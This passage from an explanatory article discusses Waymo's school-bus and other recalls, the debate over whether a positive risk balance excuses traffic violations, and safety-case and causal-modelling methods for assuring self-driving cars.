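In 2026 NHTSA also published a recall of Waymo software that could let cars drive into standing water on faster roads. Another NHTSA recall notice covers Waymo cars that could enter closed motorway construction zones at speed. In both cases Waymo restricted where or when its cars drive while it worked on a remedy.

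### Whether a good average can excuse a violation

If engineers count only collisions, each of these drives past a school bus was a success. Waymo cited the average when it announced the school bus recall, saying that its cars had "twelve times fewer injury crashes" involving pedestrians than human drivers, which is the 92% reduction.

Such comparisons are based on *positive risk balance*, the requirement that automated cars cause less harm overall than human drivers. A German government ethics commission made it a condition for licensing in 2017. Koopman and Widen describe it as the main criterion in Waymo's public safety statements.

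They accept a positive risk balance as necessary but not sufficient. In one of their hypothetical cases, automated cars halve the number of road deaths, but everyone they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. They expect the public to reject this outcome even though fewer people die, because the risk has shifted to especially vulnerable people. They take the same view of deaths that result from breaking traffic law, for example by rolling through stop signs.

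They also argue that the law should judge a computer driver as it judges a person, with the manufacturer responsible. A driver with 40 years of faultless driving is still guilty if he runs a red light while drunk and causes a crash, and saving 1,000 lives does not excuse a homicide. In their view, a company that considers a traffic rule too strict should lobby to change it.

The usual reply, which Koopman and Widen attribute to Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND, is that the perfect should not be the enemy of the good. Suppose that human drivers in a city would seriously injure 100 people a year and robotaxis covering the same distance would injure 20. A regulator that keeps the robotaxis off the road until they never pass a stopped school bus accepts 80 additional injuries a year, which are real even though nobody can identify the people who would have been spared.

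This reply is a strong argument against banning a fleet but a much weaker one against requiring a correction. Waymo's cars kept driving while the company changed the software, so the city did not have to give up the lower injury rate to get cars that wait for school buses. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and still decided on a recall. Koopman and Widen note that NHTSA has not historically considered the overall balance of risk in its decisions. A lower average injury rate is a reason to let a fleet keep driving, but it doesn't excuse a known violation that the company can correct at reasonable cost.

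The Austin district's request is harder to judge because the district asked for a temporary halt. If human drivers replaced the robotaxis at those hours, some of them would also pass school buses, as five did on 12 January. A fair comparison would cover only the streets around schools at those times and would include both violations and injuries. Neither the city-wide crash figures nor the district's list of violations allows that comparison. The severity of incidents also matters. In the same month, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school in California, and NHTSA opened a separate investigation.

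### Safety cases

Manufacturers have to combine crash statistics, component tests and compliance with rules into one judgement, which they present in a safety case. This is often a tree that divides a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. For example, "the car is safe in Austin" might include the narrower claim "it stays stopped for school buses", supported by simulations, recorded encounters and a review of the priority rules.

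UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous vehicles, is built around the safety case. It defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk "as defined by the safety case", so the safety case itself sets the level of risk that counts as acceptable. Koopman and Widen observe that this gives its writers considerable latitude. A company could make total injuries its only criterion and never mention school buses. The standard's long lists of topics to consider make such an omission easier to notice, but the company still has to decide what its cars should do around a school bus.

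When engineers write the safety argument also matters. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) find that carmakers often assemble it at the end of development. Engineers who collect evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have. Loba and colleagues propose that engineers start the argument with the first concept and revise it with each design change and after release. Under this approach, Waymo's engineers would have asked at the August update which existing claims depended on the old predictions.

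Researchers at the University of York developed two widely used safety assurance methods, AMLAS and SACE. Engineers use AMLAS to assure a single learned component in six stages, from its safety requirements through data, training and testing to its integration into the system. Each stage produces part of the safety argument. AMLAS starts from safety requirements that somebody has already assigned to the component. These can come from SACE, which covers the whole autonomous system and its surroundings and requires engineers to define a safe operating concept. However, people using SACE must still decide which behaviour is safe.

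Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, criticise AMLAS for concentrating on development and relying on manual work. Their framework, written with an engineer from the British company Wayve, covers end-to-end driving. It uses Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby in which engineers also record *defeaters*, reasons why a claim might be false. For the claim that a car stays stopped for school buses, a defeater might be that the tests include no case in which the car appears to block the bus. The engineers must then refute each defeater or openly accept the remaining risk.

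To find all the claims, Chen and colleagues divide development into requirements, testing and the period after release. Within each phase they examine people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment, a checklist from manufacturing. They present this as a way to achieve completeness, but engineers can fill in every heading without thinking of a car that tries to get out of a school bus's way.

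Waymo's 2023 description of its safety case divides hazards into three layers: the architecture of the vehicle, its behaviour in traffic and the operation of the service. The school bus problem began in the behavioural layer, and field monitoring, which belongs to the operational layer, found it. The remote assistant's wrong answer was an operational failure that affected the vehicle's behaviour. The layers help engineers decide who should look for a hazard, but Waymo sets its own acceptance criteria for each layer.

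Yu and colleagues designed two reusable argument patterns for cars that take spoken or written instructions. One supports the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other supports the claim that it accepts safe ones. Both are necessary because a car that rejected every instruction would satisfy the first pattern but never reach its destination. Engineers work through nine situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing, and attach evidence to each.

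The evidence in the example comes from a simulator in which other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. The patterns also do not define "dangerous". Overtaking a bus is harmless on an empty motorway but illegal when the bus has its stop arm extended, and the car cannot reliably distinguish the two cases unless its developers have decided where the boundary lies and tested the car there.

### Causal models of the operating domain

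Much of the evidence in a safety case holds only under the conditions in which engineers collected it. Some researchers propose recording these dependencies in a *causal model*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect. For example, one arrow might lead from heavy rain to the camera missing pedestrians, and another from heavy rain to the laser scanner missing them.

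Illustrative figures show what engineers gain from this:

| | Dry | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Camera misses a pedestrian | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Laser scanner misses a pedestrian | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Share of encounters during testing | 98% | 2% |
| Share of encounters in a new city | 80% | 20% |

Across all the tests, each sensor misses about 1.4 pedestrians in 1,000. Rain affects both sensors at once, so the chance that both miss the same pedestrian has to be calculated separately for wet and dry conditions. This gives a combined rate of nine in a million, whereas multiplying the two overall rates as if the sensors were independent gives about two in a million. In the rainier city, the combined rate is 81 in a million. The model therefore corrects for dependent failures and for unrepresentative roads, as long as rain is the only common cause.

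It can also preserve some evidence after an update. A heated cover for the camera changes how rain affects the camera but not how often it rains, so engineers can keep the weather data and repeat only the camera tests. They can keep less evidence with an end-to-end network, because retraining may change how every condition affects the car's driving. In BMW's framework, which uses related methods, engineers measure how different factors influence each sensor, simulate many combinations and calculate which factors contribute most to the remaining risk.

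A causal model contains only the factors someone thought to include. In the school bus case, the missing arrow led from the car's assessment that it was blocking the bus to its decision to drive on. An engineer who had drawn that arrow before August 2025 would probably have noticed the conflict between the two requirements without assigning any probabilities.
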